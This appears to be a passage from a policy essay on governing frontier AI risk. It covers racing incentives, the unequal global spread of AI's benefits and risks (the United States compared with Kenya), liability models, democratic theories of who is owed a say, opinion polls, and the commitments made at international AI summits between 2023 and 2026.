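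In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disputed the logic of the race: "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Irving thinks the danger is now so great that it is irrational for anyone to continue this work, and that if one company stopped, others would find it easier to follow.

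Whether a firm keeps racing can depend on how likely a disaster is. Suppose racing alone is worth 10 to a firm, a joint stop is worth 4, and a disaster would reduce the firm's payoff by 100. If its rival has already stopped, racing is worth 10 − 100*p*, where *p* is the probability of disaster. That is more than 4 when the risk is below 6%, so the firm keeps racing, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 6%, it prefers to stop as well. The remaining problem is trust, because each firm will stop if it is confident that the other has. Whether it should stop first depends on how much safer that would make the world and whether its rival would follow.

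Irving is right that the companies cannot say the danger is enormous and also assume they are in a prisoner's dilemma. But each firm acts on its own estimate of the danger, and a rival that thinks the risk is 1% will keep racing. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, did not yet agree that stopping alone was rational, but was much less sure of that view than before the summer's incidents.

In September, Amodei called for a slower pace of frontier AI development in an essay that major developers backed, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could make serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

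OpenAI and Anthropic paused training during the summer, which showed that companies can stop for a while. But each was dealing with its own incidents, so those short pauses provide little evidence about whether rivals would follow a company that stopped for longer.

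## Which countries gain from frontier AI and which bear its risks

The United States has 4% of the world's people but most of the AI industry, the kind of imbalance that leads a host country to accept too much risk. Almost 80% of people live outside the United States and China. But they also gain something from AI, and many of their governments are asking for more of it.

### Where the industry is

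American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a new UN body. One hundred companies, mostly from the same two countries, account for 40% of the world's private spending on research and development, according to a study by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reported in UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025).

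The best data are on computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where AI chips go, and finds that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The US share is about 17 times its share of world population, compared with 0.6 times for China and 0.2 times for all other countries combined. Per person, the United States has therefore added roughly 75 times as much AI computing power as the world outside the two countries.

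Companies from one country can control and profit from chips located in another. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the activities that a country's companies carry out from those that take place on its territory. Swiss companies carry out nine activities in the AI supply chain, but only one of them takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with four activities on its territory and one carried out by its own companies. Ownership is at least as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

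There are no good international figures for AI profits or the tax on them, but revenue gives some idea. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. The chip designer Nvidia supplies over 60% of AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It recorded about $11 billion of income tax in the year to January 2025, though not all of that went to the US government. By comparison, Kenya's revenue authority collected about $20 billion in total taxes in the year to June 2025.

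### The United States and Kenya

Kenya has no frontier developer and only a small part in the industry. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Nairobi had labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. The comparison below uses approximate figures for 2025, except for computing power.

| | United States | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 347 million (4.2% of the world) | 58 million (0.7%) |
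| Income per person | $90,000 | $2,500 |
| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others | None |
| Share of new AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | Very little |
| Main tax on developers | 21% of profits | About 3% of sales to Kenyans |
| Power over developers | Can regulate or stop their work | Can restrict their sales in Kenya |
| Deaths if everyone died | 347 million | 58 million |

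A Kenyan law that took effect in December 2024 treats a tenth of a foreign digital company's sales in Kenya as profit and taxes that profit at 30%.

This table understates Kenya's gains because it leaves out the benefits to AI users. If AI developers capture as little of the benefit as the innovators in Nordhaus's study, most of it will go to users. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* counts 1.2 billion AI users, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But two in three people use AI in some rich countries, compared with about 5% in many of the poorest. Use is much higher in Kenya, where 42% of internet users had used ChatGPT in the past month, according to a 2025 survey published by DataReportal. That was the highest share of any country surveyed.

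People can use a chatbot without getting richer from it. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Most likely, Kenya will gain something from AI and the United States will gain much more, while a Kenyan and an American face the same chance of dying in an extinction caused by AI.

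### Harms that depend on a country's defences

Smaller catastrophes would affect countries less equally. A government with few security staff takes longer to notice a cyberattack and restore services. In July 2023 hackers disrupted eCitizen, the website through which Kenyans use more than 5,000 government services, and people had trouble getting visas and buying train tickets. The attackers used ordinary methods, but AI could make similar attacks cheaper and more frequent. Rich countries have better defences, but they also have more systems to attack, whereas hackers can't encrypt the records of a clinic that keeps them on paper.

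If an engineered disease spread worldwide, Kenya would probably wait longer than the United States for a vaccine, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten Kenyans had received a full course, compared with more than six in ten Americans. Yet the United States recorded far more deaths per head, partly because Kenyans are much younger on average and partly because many deaths in Kenya went unrecorded. Kenya's younger population would not protect it from an engineered virus that killed young adults. Weak defences make a country more vulnerable, but they aren't enough to predict its death toll.

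Countries also differ in how well they can judge the danger. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Kenya's government, for example, would have to rely on the developers' own safety reports or on checks by outsiders.

### Are the exposed countries wronged?

If Kenya's government decided that frontier AI was too dangerous, it could ban chatbots, but Kenyans would then lose the benefits and still face nearly all the risk. The best argument that exposed countries are wronged is that the risk is compulsory, while the benefits are optional and usually have to be paid for.

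Some civil society groups called the current pattern of AI development "neocolonial" in a joint statement that CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation, published before a UN meeting on AI in July. UN News (2026) reported that Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, said the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high".

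Some poor countries plainly benefit from frontier AI, which weakens the complaint that they carry its risks without reward. But the wrong of imposing those risks without consent doesn't depend on whether they benefit. If a neighbour stores explosives in his cellar and gives everyone on the street free firewood, some families may be better off overall, but they can all still object to the explosives.

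### Caution also costs poorer countries

Delaying AI could lead to more deaths in Kenya than in a rich country, because Kenya has fewer doctors and more deaths that better medicine could prevent. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied almost 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI system checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without one. The study found no clear difference in whether patients said they had recovered, so it is stronger evidence that the system improved care than that it saved lives.

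People have similar hopes for AI in schools, farming and disaster warnings. UNDP reports that flood forecasting systems in north-east India doubled the accuracy of predictions. In a survey of 21 countries, 70% of people in countries with low or medium development expected AI to make them more productive, compared with 64% overall, according to Gulf News' *UN report warns AI may widen gap between rich and poor*.

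About 60,000 Kenyan children under five die each year. If better AI would prevent 5% of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 3,000 more deaths, or about 0.005% of Kenya's population. The delay would therefore be expected to prevent more Kenyan deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.005 percentage points. Including adults who die of treatable diseases would raise that threshold, perhaps several times over, but the threshold would still be a small fraction of the risks that some developers talk about.

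Slowing frontier development would also leave existing tools available. The Nairobi clinics used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now far behind the best. Kenyan clinics that lack AI today more often need money, electricity, a reliable connection or trained staff than a more powerful model. A long halt would still have real drawbacks, because some future cures may depend on frontier progress and cheap models tend to follow expensive ones. But AI's benefits to poor countries are a much stronger argument against withholding today's AI from them than against delaying the next generation.

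### What developing-country governments ask for

The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that includes Kenya, set out its priorities at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Speaking for the group and China, Uruguay called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for training, stronger institutions, finance, practical partnerships and better coordination within the UN. It endorsed "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI but did not mention extinction, loss of control or engineered disease.

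Kenya's AI strategy, published in March 2025, focuses on infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, says that India and many other developing countries judge AI governance by who gets access to frontier models and on what terms.

These governments have good reasons for their priorities. A country without reliable electricity has more urgent problems than an AI catastrophe whose probability is disputed. Controls that rich countries justify on safety grounds can also keep technology out of poor ones. The Group of 77 (2026) warned in May that measures restricting the flow of technology could widen the gap. Spending on computers and experts is also partly spending on safety, because a government needs its own to check developers' claims.

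But countries can ask for access without accepting extreme risk. The bloc's statements are compromises among more than a hundred governments, so leaving out extreme risk may mean only that they could not agree or had other priorities. The May statement also said that voluntary approaches were not enough to address "systemic risks" and that excluding most of the world's population was unacceptable. Kenya itself joined an international network of government AI safety institutes in 2024. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from an organisation of developing countries, called for a share of the benefits and said in the same passage that a handful of large economies could not decide the rules alone.

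Access to AI on terms set by others might even make a country more dependent. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that UN-backed access arrangements could reinforce reliance on rich countries' infrastructure. A Kenyan ministry that ran its services on an American model would benefit, but would find it harder to criticise the company supplying the model.

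### Could developers pay for the risk?

If Kenyans cannot refuse the risk, perhaps someone could compensate them for it. American agencies value a life at $10 million, which implies that an average American would want about $10,000 to accept a 0.1% chance of death. Average income in Kenya is about one thirty-sixth as high. If the payment fell in proportion, each Kenyan would get about $280, and the whole country about $16 billion. At the American rate, the total would be $580 billion. By comparison, the UN Secretary-General has asked for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in all developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*.

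Scaling the payment by income is also hard to defend, because it makes poor people cheaper to endanger. A payment might make the risk fairer, but no amount would count as consent unless the people who received it could have refused it and avoided the risk. If Kenya returned the money, its people would still be in danger unless the work stopped.

#### Nuclear accidents and falling satellites

Governments more often arrange for victims to be compensated after the harm. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, which covers nuclear accidents in much of western Europe, victims can claim only from the reactor's operator, and they don't have to prove it was careless. The operator must have at least €700 million of insurance or other cover. If that runs out, the state where the reactor stands provides the next €500 million, and the member states together provide another €300 million. Victims have 30 years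 to claim for injuries and 10 years for property damage. The Vienna Convention of 1963 works in a similar way but lets countries set their own limits.

These amounts are small next to the cost of a serious accident. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has come to roughly $70 billion, nearly all of it beyond what the Paris scheme would cover. Japan was outside that scheme, and its government had to rescue the operator. The conventions also do little for victims if the country at fault has not joined. The Soviet Union, for example, had not joined when the Chernobyl reactor exploded.

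Under the 1972 space liability convention, a state that launches an object, or from whose territory somebody launches it, is absolutely liable for damage the object does on the ground. The state pays even if a private company made the launch, and its liability has no upper limit. The injured state claims through diplomats, and if the two sides fail to agree within a year, either can have a commission set up. The commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed that it will be.

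On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a vast area. Nobody was hurt. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability. Canada did not have to prove carelessness, but it recovered only about a fifth of its costs, even though it was a rich country and the culprit was easy to identify.

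A rule like this for AI would give the host state a direct financial reason to regulate its developers, whereas the nuclear conventions give only a weak one. The United States and China would probably resist it for the same reason.

#### Who should be liable for AI?

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics identifies four parts of such schemes that would suit AI: liability without fault, a single party that victims can claim from, shared compensation funds, and international pooling of risk. Each has a drawback. Public money in a fund could leave taxpayers with the losses while companies keep the profits. High insurance requirements could shut out poor countries. Choosing the single party is harder than it was for reactors, because a harmful AI service may combine an American model with software from a small company in Nairobi that could not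 pay for a disaster. Tran does not propose an institution and doubts that rival powers would agree on one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, puts liability on frontier developers and exempts businesses that only use their models. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would be liable, even if they were not at fault, if a model killed 100 people, seriously injured 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. If several developers had contributed to the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. A company could not avoid liability by arguing that the AI had acted unexpectedly.

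Kenyans might be able to use such a law. The bill lets "any person" who suffers catastrophic harm sue if someone in the state was harmed or if the model was available in or accessed from that state. If California passed the bill, a literal reading would let a Kenyan sue over a model that people also used in California. But American courts are often reluctant to apply state law to injuries abroad, and they can send foreign victims' claims back to the victims' own countries. After a gas leak at the plant of Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, an American court sent the victims' claims to India, where the company settled for $470 million.

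#### When the money runs out

Winning in court would not guarantee payment. If an AI disaster killed ten million people and a court awarded $10 million for each, a developer worth $1 trillion could pay at most 1% of the $100 trillion award, and its value would probably collapse after the disaster. The model bill requires neither insurance nor a compensation fund, so victims would depend on whatever the company had left. Insurers could not cover the rest, and neither could the US government, since the US economy produces only about $30 trillion a year. The Marshall Islands' tribunal ran short of money to pay damages of about $2 billion.

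Liability could not compensate anyone after an extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive damages. It is still worth having for disasters that a company can survive, because the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to be careful, and some of the same precautions would make larger disasters less likely.

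## Who is owed a say over frontier AI risk

People who want protection from an AI catastrophe, not just compensation afterwards, need some influence over the decision to take the risk. Political philosophers have long disagreed about who is entitled to such influence. Some of their theories would give a farmer in Kenya the same claim to a say over an American training run as an American has, while others would give the farmer none.

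### The all-affected principle

Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Much of the principle's appeal is its simplicity, as Fung and Gray (2024) note in *The All-Affected Principle*, but it is much harder to say who counts as affected.

Suppose the US government must decide whether to let a company train a model that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If the training goes well, it will affect the model's users, workers whose jobs change, and people living near the data centre, but if it goes badly, it will affect the whole world. The government therefore can't know who will be affected until after it has decided.

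Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, found a deeper problem, which is that who votes can change the result, and the result determines who is affected. Suppose Britain votes on whether to give 5% of its GDP to its former African colonies. If only Britons vote and they refuse, nothing changes for the Africans, so under the principle they had no right to vote. But if they had voted, the proposal might have passed. Goodin concluded that the principle is coherent only if it includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which gives nearly everybody a say in nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this reasoning but objects that philosophers can then no longer use the principle to draw boundaries, which was its purpose.

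David Owen defends the "actually affected" version in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012). One way to make it work is to compare the available options. The Africans are affected even if Britain refuses, because they miss out on money they could have had. Likewise, the decision on the training run affects everyone, because it determines whether they face a 1% chance of death. This gives the whole world a say over the training run, but not over every American parking rule.

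Other philosophers would give people influence in proportion to their stake. *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) argues that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects that person's interests. Everyone faces the same chance of dying from the training run, but a 20-year-old would lose more years than an 80-year-old, and a dying patient might have a lot to gain. American agencies value a life at $10 million, which makes a 1% risk of death as bad as losing $100,000. An employee of the developer whose shares would gain $5 million therefore has about 50 times as much at stake as most people. But 5,000 such employees would together have the weight of only 250,000 ordinary people, or 0.003% of the world's votes.

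Under the rival *all-subjected principle*, only people whom a decision binds have a claim to take part in it. Its supporters think democracy exists to justify making people obey laws. An American licence for the training run would bind the company and others under American law but would not require a Kenyan to do anything.

| Who should have a say | Who that includes for the training run |
|---|---|
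| Those the outcome actually affects | Unknown until afterwards |
| Those it might affect | Everyone alive, and perhaps future people |
| Those affected, in proportion to stake | Everyone, with more weight for people who have most to lose or gain |
| Those subject to the decision | People under American law |

Laura Valentini argues in *Who Should Decide?* (2024) that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle can settle every case. The all-subjected principle seems particularly weak here, because it gives a say to people whom a foreign government fines but not to people whom that government exposes to a chance of death.

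### Objections to asking the whole world

Frederick Whelan pointed out in 1983 that a group cannot vote on its own membership, because somebody first has to decide who may vote on that. Letting affected people decide who is affected raises the same question again. One reply is that the principle of giving affected people a say is a standard for judging whether a decision was democratic, so nobody has to vote on it. Arrhenius discusses the wider dispute in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. Whelan's objection matters less for a risk of extinction, because there is little doubt that such a risk affects every living person.

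Another objection is that the principle has no limits. Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman with four marriage proposals. Her choice greatly affects all four men, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Supporters can answer that the principle covers only certain interests. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* restricts it to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Unlike the suitors, who have no right to marry her, people facing a catastrophic risk have a strong claim to stay alive.

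David Miller and Sarah Song defend national self-government. Miller thinks democracy works best among people who trust each other enough to accept losing a vote, and Song argues that states provide the rights and institutions that make citizens political equals. A world electorate would have little of that trust and few of those institutions. These are good reasons not to set up a world parliament with power over everything, but they apply less to an agreed limit on one danger. A people also cannot govern itself if another country's decision kills it. Australia made a similar argument when it claimed the right to decide whether its people would be exposed to fallout from French nuclear tests.

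The most basic challenge is explaining why being affected by a decision should give anyone a right to take part in it. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* examines five possible reasons, including protecting people's interests and treating them fairly, and rejects them all. If the aim is to protect Kenyans, for instance, a careful regulator might do that better than a vote would.

Owen distinguishes between having one's interests considered and having a vote. People affected by a decision are entitled to have the decision-makers consider their interests and justify the choice to them, but only members of the political community are entitled to vote. The United States would have to count a Kenyan death as seriously as an American one and explain why the risk was worth taking, which is more than the international duty to consult requires. But it would still be judging its own case,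 and it has a reason to undercount harm abroad. Some outside power over the decision therefore seems necessary, even if not everyone on Earth gets a vote.

### Does risk alone wrong anyone?

People might also have a right not to be endangered by others. Nozick asked how likely harm must be before an act violates someone's rights, and *Risk Ethics* treats this question as the central difficulty for theories based on rights. If any probability is enough, almost every activity violates somebody's rights, but if the harm must be certain, a drunk driver who gets home safely has violated nobody's.

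Nozick considered letting people impose risks as long as they compensated anyone they hurt. Under that rule, people would still live in fear of some harms, even ones that can be compensated, and those who were never hurt would get nothing for their fear.

In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that people have a claim against being harmed but no separate claim against being put at risk. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, the chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. The man has behaved terribly, but on this view he has not infringed the stranger's rights. Likewise, a developer that took a 1% chance of killing everyone would have wronged nobody if no harm resulted.

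This is hard to accept. John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk takes away a person's safe options. Hiding traps on a footpath does this even if the walker misses them. Someone who knew about the traps could take another path, but nobody can move away from a risk of human extinction. Even if Thomson is right, governments can forbid reckless conduct before it harms anyone, as they do with drunk driving.

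*Contractualists* think an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject, but they disagree about how to assess risk. Suppose a vaccine saves each of ten million children from a week of fever but will kill about ten of them, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones. Those who judge by prospects look at each child's chances before vaccination, and parents might reasonably accept a one-in-a-million risk of death. Those who judge by outcomes compare a child who dies with a child who has a fever, and reject the vaccine.

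The two methods give much the same answer for extinction. The vaccine is almost certain to kill somebody, although each child's risk is tiny. Extinction would kill everyone, so the chance that somebody dies is the same as each person's chance of dying, and judging by outcomes gives nobody a stronger complaint.

Contractualists face a harder problem because they usually compare one person's complaint with another's and do not add complaints up. A healthy person would lose a 1% chance of survival if the training went ahead, while a dying patient might lose a 20% chance if it did not. On a simple comparison the patient's complaint is stronger, even though the training endangers eight billion people, and most people would think that number should matter.

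### Why drivers don't need everyone's permission

If people had to get consent from everyone they endangered, nobody could drive. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, including many pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. A strict right against risk would rule out most of normal life, which philosophers call the *paralysis problem*. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, answers that the right not to be exposed to risk has to be balanced against other people's rights to act.

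Sven Ove Hansson's more specific solution is that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians accept some danger from cars, and in return they can drive, ride in ambulances and buy food that arrived by lorry. People impose similar risks on each other and share the benefits.

The exchange looks unfair to Kenya, which does not endanger Americans in any comparable way and will probably gain much less from frontier AI. This weakens the argument that frontier AI meets Hansson's test because medicines and cheap expertise will reach everyone. Pedestrians also vote for the legislatures that set speed limits and ban drunk driving, even though they don't approve each journey. Kenyans have no vote on the American rules for AI, and very few such rules exist.

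The risks also differ greatly in size. About 7,000 pedestrians die on American roads each year, so the average American's yearly risk is roughly one in 50,000. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade works out at about 1% a year, 500 times as high. His estimate may be far too high, but even if the two risks were equal, road deaths happen separately, so governments can learn from them and make cars safer, whereas nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

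Catastrophic AI risk probably differs in kind from the risk of driving. People make billions of journeys a day, and ordinary life would halt if each one needed the consent of everyone it put at risk. This paralysis problem gives little reason to excuse catastrophic AI risk, because only a few companies train frontier models, and asking for wider agreement on what they may do would not bring ordinary life to a halt.

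### People who would die without AI

A ban or long delay would also be imposed on people without their consent. About 60 million people die every year, and better AI might save some of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban that could last for decades and concedes that this would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities.

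Nick Bostrom has argued that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something. This is a fair point against treating a halt as the safe choice. But surgeons get their patients' consent before operating. Some people would accept the risk of superintelligence and others would not, and building it would expose all of them to that risk.

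The seriously ill have a real claim to a say over any limit on AI, because a limit could delay a cure they need. A ban would stop somebody else from making the cure, much as holding back a lifeguard stops him from saving a swimmer. A government that imposed one would therefore be doing more than letting patients die, which weakens the distinction between it and a developer who kills people by causing an extinction.

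A delay has the advantage of being reversible. If the next generation of models turns out to be safe, a government can lift the ban, though too late to help some patients.

### Future people

Around 130 million babies are born each year, so more than a billion people who do not yet exist will probably be alive in ten years. If future people count as affected, people alive today are a small minority of those with a stake in the decision.

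In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that we cannot affect future people, apart from close descendants. The usual reason for this view is that even small changes today alter who meets whom and which children they have. In a few generations, a different policy would produce different people, so nobody alive then could say that another policy would have been better for them. Extinction is a starker case, because the people it prevented would never exist to complain.

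Many philosophers find this conclusion absurd. Burying nuclear waste where it will poison a town in 300 years seems wrong even if the townspeople owe their existence to the same policy. The answer may not change the decision much, because people alive today and their children already have strong reasons to avoid extinction. Counting future people would matter most if the living were tempted to gamble, for example because a very old population wanted longer lives and had few years to lose.

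### What people say when pollsters ask

In September 2026, Politico published a poll of people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. In each country, 45% to 51% thought AI development had gone far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks, according to Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* (2026). Between 31% and 40% wanted more powerful models for their possible benefits. More than half in every country thought there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

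Pollsters have asked people in individual countries more directly about superhuman AI. In early 2025, 60% of 2,344 British adults told YouGov they favoured banning the development of "smarter-than-human" models (Slashdot, *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*, 2025). That autumn, 64% of 2,000 American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development (Future of Life Institute, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 2025). A year later, more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

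Poll results depend heavily on the question. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) gave 1,007 likely American voters a series of choices between two policies for the most advanced AI. While 63% chose an outright ban over no regulation, only 21% chose a ban over mandatory safety standards, and 66% chose the standards. The institute, like the Future of Life Institute, wants stricter rules, so it deserves credit for publishing a result that shows how soft support for a ban is.

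Surveys that cover more countries use vaguer questions and find more positive views of AI. Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). The British firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. Nigerians were the most optimistic, and Americans and Canadians the most pessimistic (GZERO Media, 2026). Neither result shows whether Nigerians would accept a 1% chance of extinction in return for the benefits they expect.

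Many people also have no settled view. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, more than 40% were neutral or unsure about AI's merits. Comparing views worldwide is harder. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that makes sense in one country can confuse people in a country where few have used AI.

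Even a perfect poll could not supply consent, because a respondent's refusal would not stop the training. A sample of 2,000 people also has no authority to accept a risk for everyone else. If 60% of the world said yes, the other 40% would still need a reason to accept the result, such as having taken part in a fair procedure.

Polls bear on hypothetical consent. Support in six rich countries for slowing AI development makes it harder to believe that well-informed people would accept the risk, though defenders of frontier AI can reply that most respondents are not well informed. Researchers could test this by informing some respondents and asking them again.

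### Treaties, votes and assemblies

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". The call did not define whose buy-in would count or how to measure it. Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that writers on AI governance concentrate too much on good outcomes and neglect who makes the decisions. They think legitimate global governance needs at least a democratic minimum, and that much of existing AI governance falls short of it. A wise limit could still lack legitimacy if two governments and five companies chose it by themselves.

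A treaty is the most familiar way for the world to agree to something. Governments can bind themselves and then make companies obey. But each government speaks for everyone on its territory, even where nobody can vote it out. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same formal standing in most treaty talks as India, with more than 1.4 billion. States that refuse to sign are generally not bound, so a treaty would give a Kenyan little protection if the United States stayed out.

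Weighted voting could correct some of the imbalance. The Council of the European Union passes many laws with the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. If the same rule applied worldwide, the United States and China could not block a limit by themselves, since they have about 21% of the world's people. They would probably insist on a system closer to the International Monetary Fund's, where votes mostly reflect economic size. The biggest decisions there need 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can veto them. Giving the host states a veto would protect everyone else poorly, but the host states might not join without one.

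People seem to trust the two main host states less than some alternatives. Across the 25 countries surveyed in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans put international scientific organisations among their top choices to decide on the development of superhuman AI, and ranked AI companies fourth.

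#### A hundred people chosen by lottery

A global citizens' assembly would give ordinary people time to learn about frontier AI risk before asking for their views. In 2021 organisers used a lottery to choose 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change. They heard from experts, deliberated online for 68 hours and presented a non-binding declaration at that year's UN climate conference.

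An AI assembly of the same size would have about four Americans, 17 Chinese people, 18 Indians and perhaps one Kenyan. It would be small enough for discussion but would miss many minorities. A group that makes up 1% of humanity would have a 37% chance of having no members in the assembly (0.99¹⁰⁰). The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* describes something between an assembly and a poll. Every other month, the project asks a sample of people from around the world about AI through an online system that also collects their reasons. This reaches more people, but they have less chance to question experts and each other.

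The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that assemblies ask everyone else to defer blindly to a few people they did not choose. Members may also change their minds during the discussion, so they no longer represent what the public thinks. Whoever picks the experts can influence the result, which would be a serious concern if AI companies or campaigners paid for the assembly. Ireland answered Lafont's objection well by leaving the final decision to voters. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended allowing abortion, and the whole electorate then decided in a 2018 referendum. A worldwide referendum is unlikely, so an assembly on AI would have to report to governments. It could still be useful if governments had to respond publicly to its recommendations before setting a limit.

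#### Speaking for people not yet born

Future people can take part only through proxies, an option Arrhenius mentions and a few countries have tried. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but not overrule them. In 2001, Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner who could ask for time to examine bills, but it did not appoint a successor when the term ended in 2006.

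A representative for future people with the power to delay decisions might be valuable for frontier AI, because even a few months could give outsiders time to check a developer's safety case. It is less clear what the representative should argue for. Future people have an interest in humanity surviving, but also in inheriting the cures and wealth AI could produce, and nobody can ask them how much risk they would accept for those benefits.

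## What governments and developers agreed between 2023 and 2026

Governments and developers have made promises about the risk from frontier AI since 2023. Most of these are not legally binding, and none sets a maximum level of risk. No global assembly has considered how much risk is acceptable.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and Kenya, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together. The declaration was not binding and set no limits on AI development.

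It did start a series of scientific reports led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, 2026) had advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and Kenya. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the report endorses no particular policy.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies would define the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate".

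Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union made a similar promise in Seoul to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for a summit in Paris in February 2025. China attended the Seoul meeting but did not sign.

The companies partly kept their promise. By the end of 2025, about a dozen of the twenty had published a safety framework. Most thresholds in these frameworks are capabilities, such as giving someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, but few frameworks specify the chance of disaster the company would accept once those are in place. A company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic has done.

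The ministers did not agree on any thresholds. In Paris, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that set no thresholds, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

Some binding law has followed, though not from the summits. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable models on its market to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed lets each developer decide which risks are acceptable. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature, but it sets no limit on catastrophic risk either.

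### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

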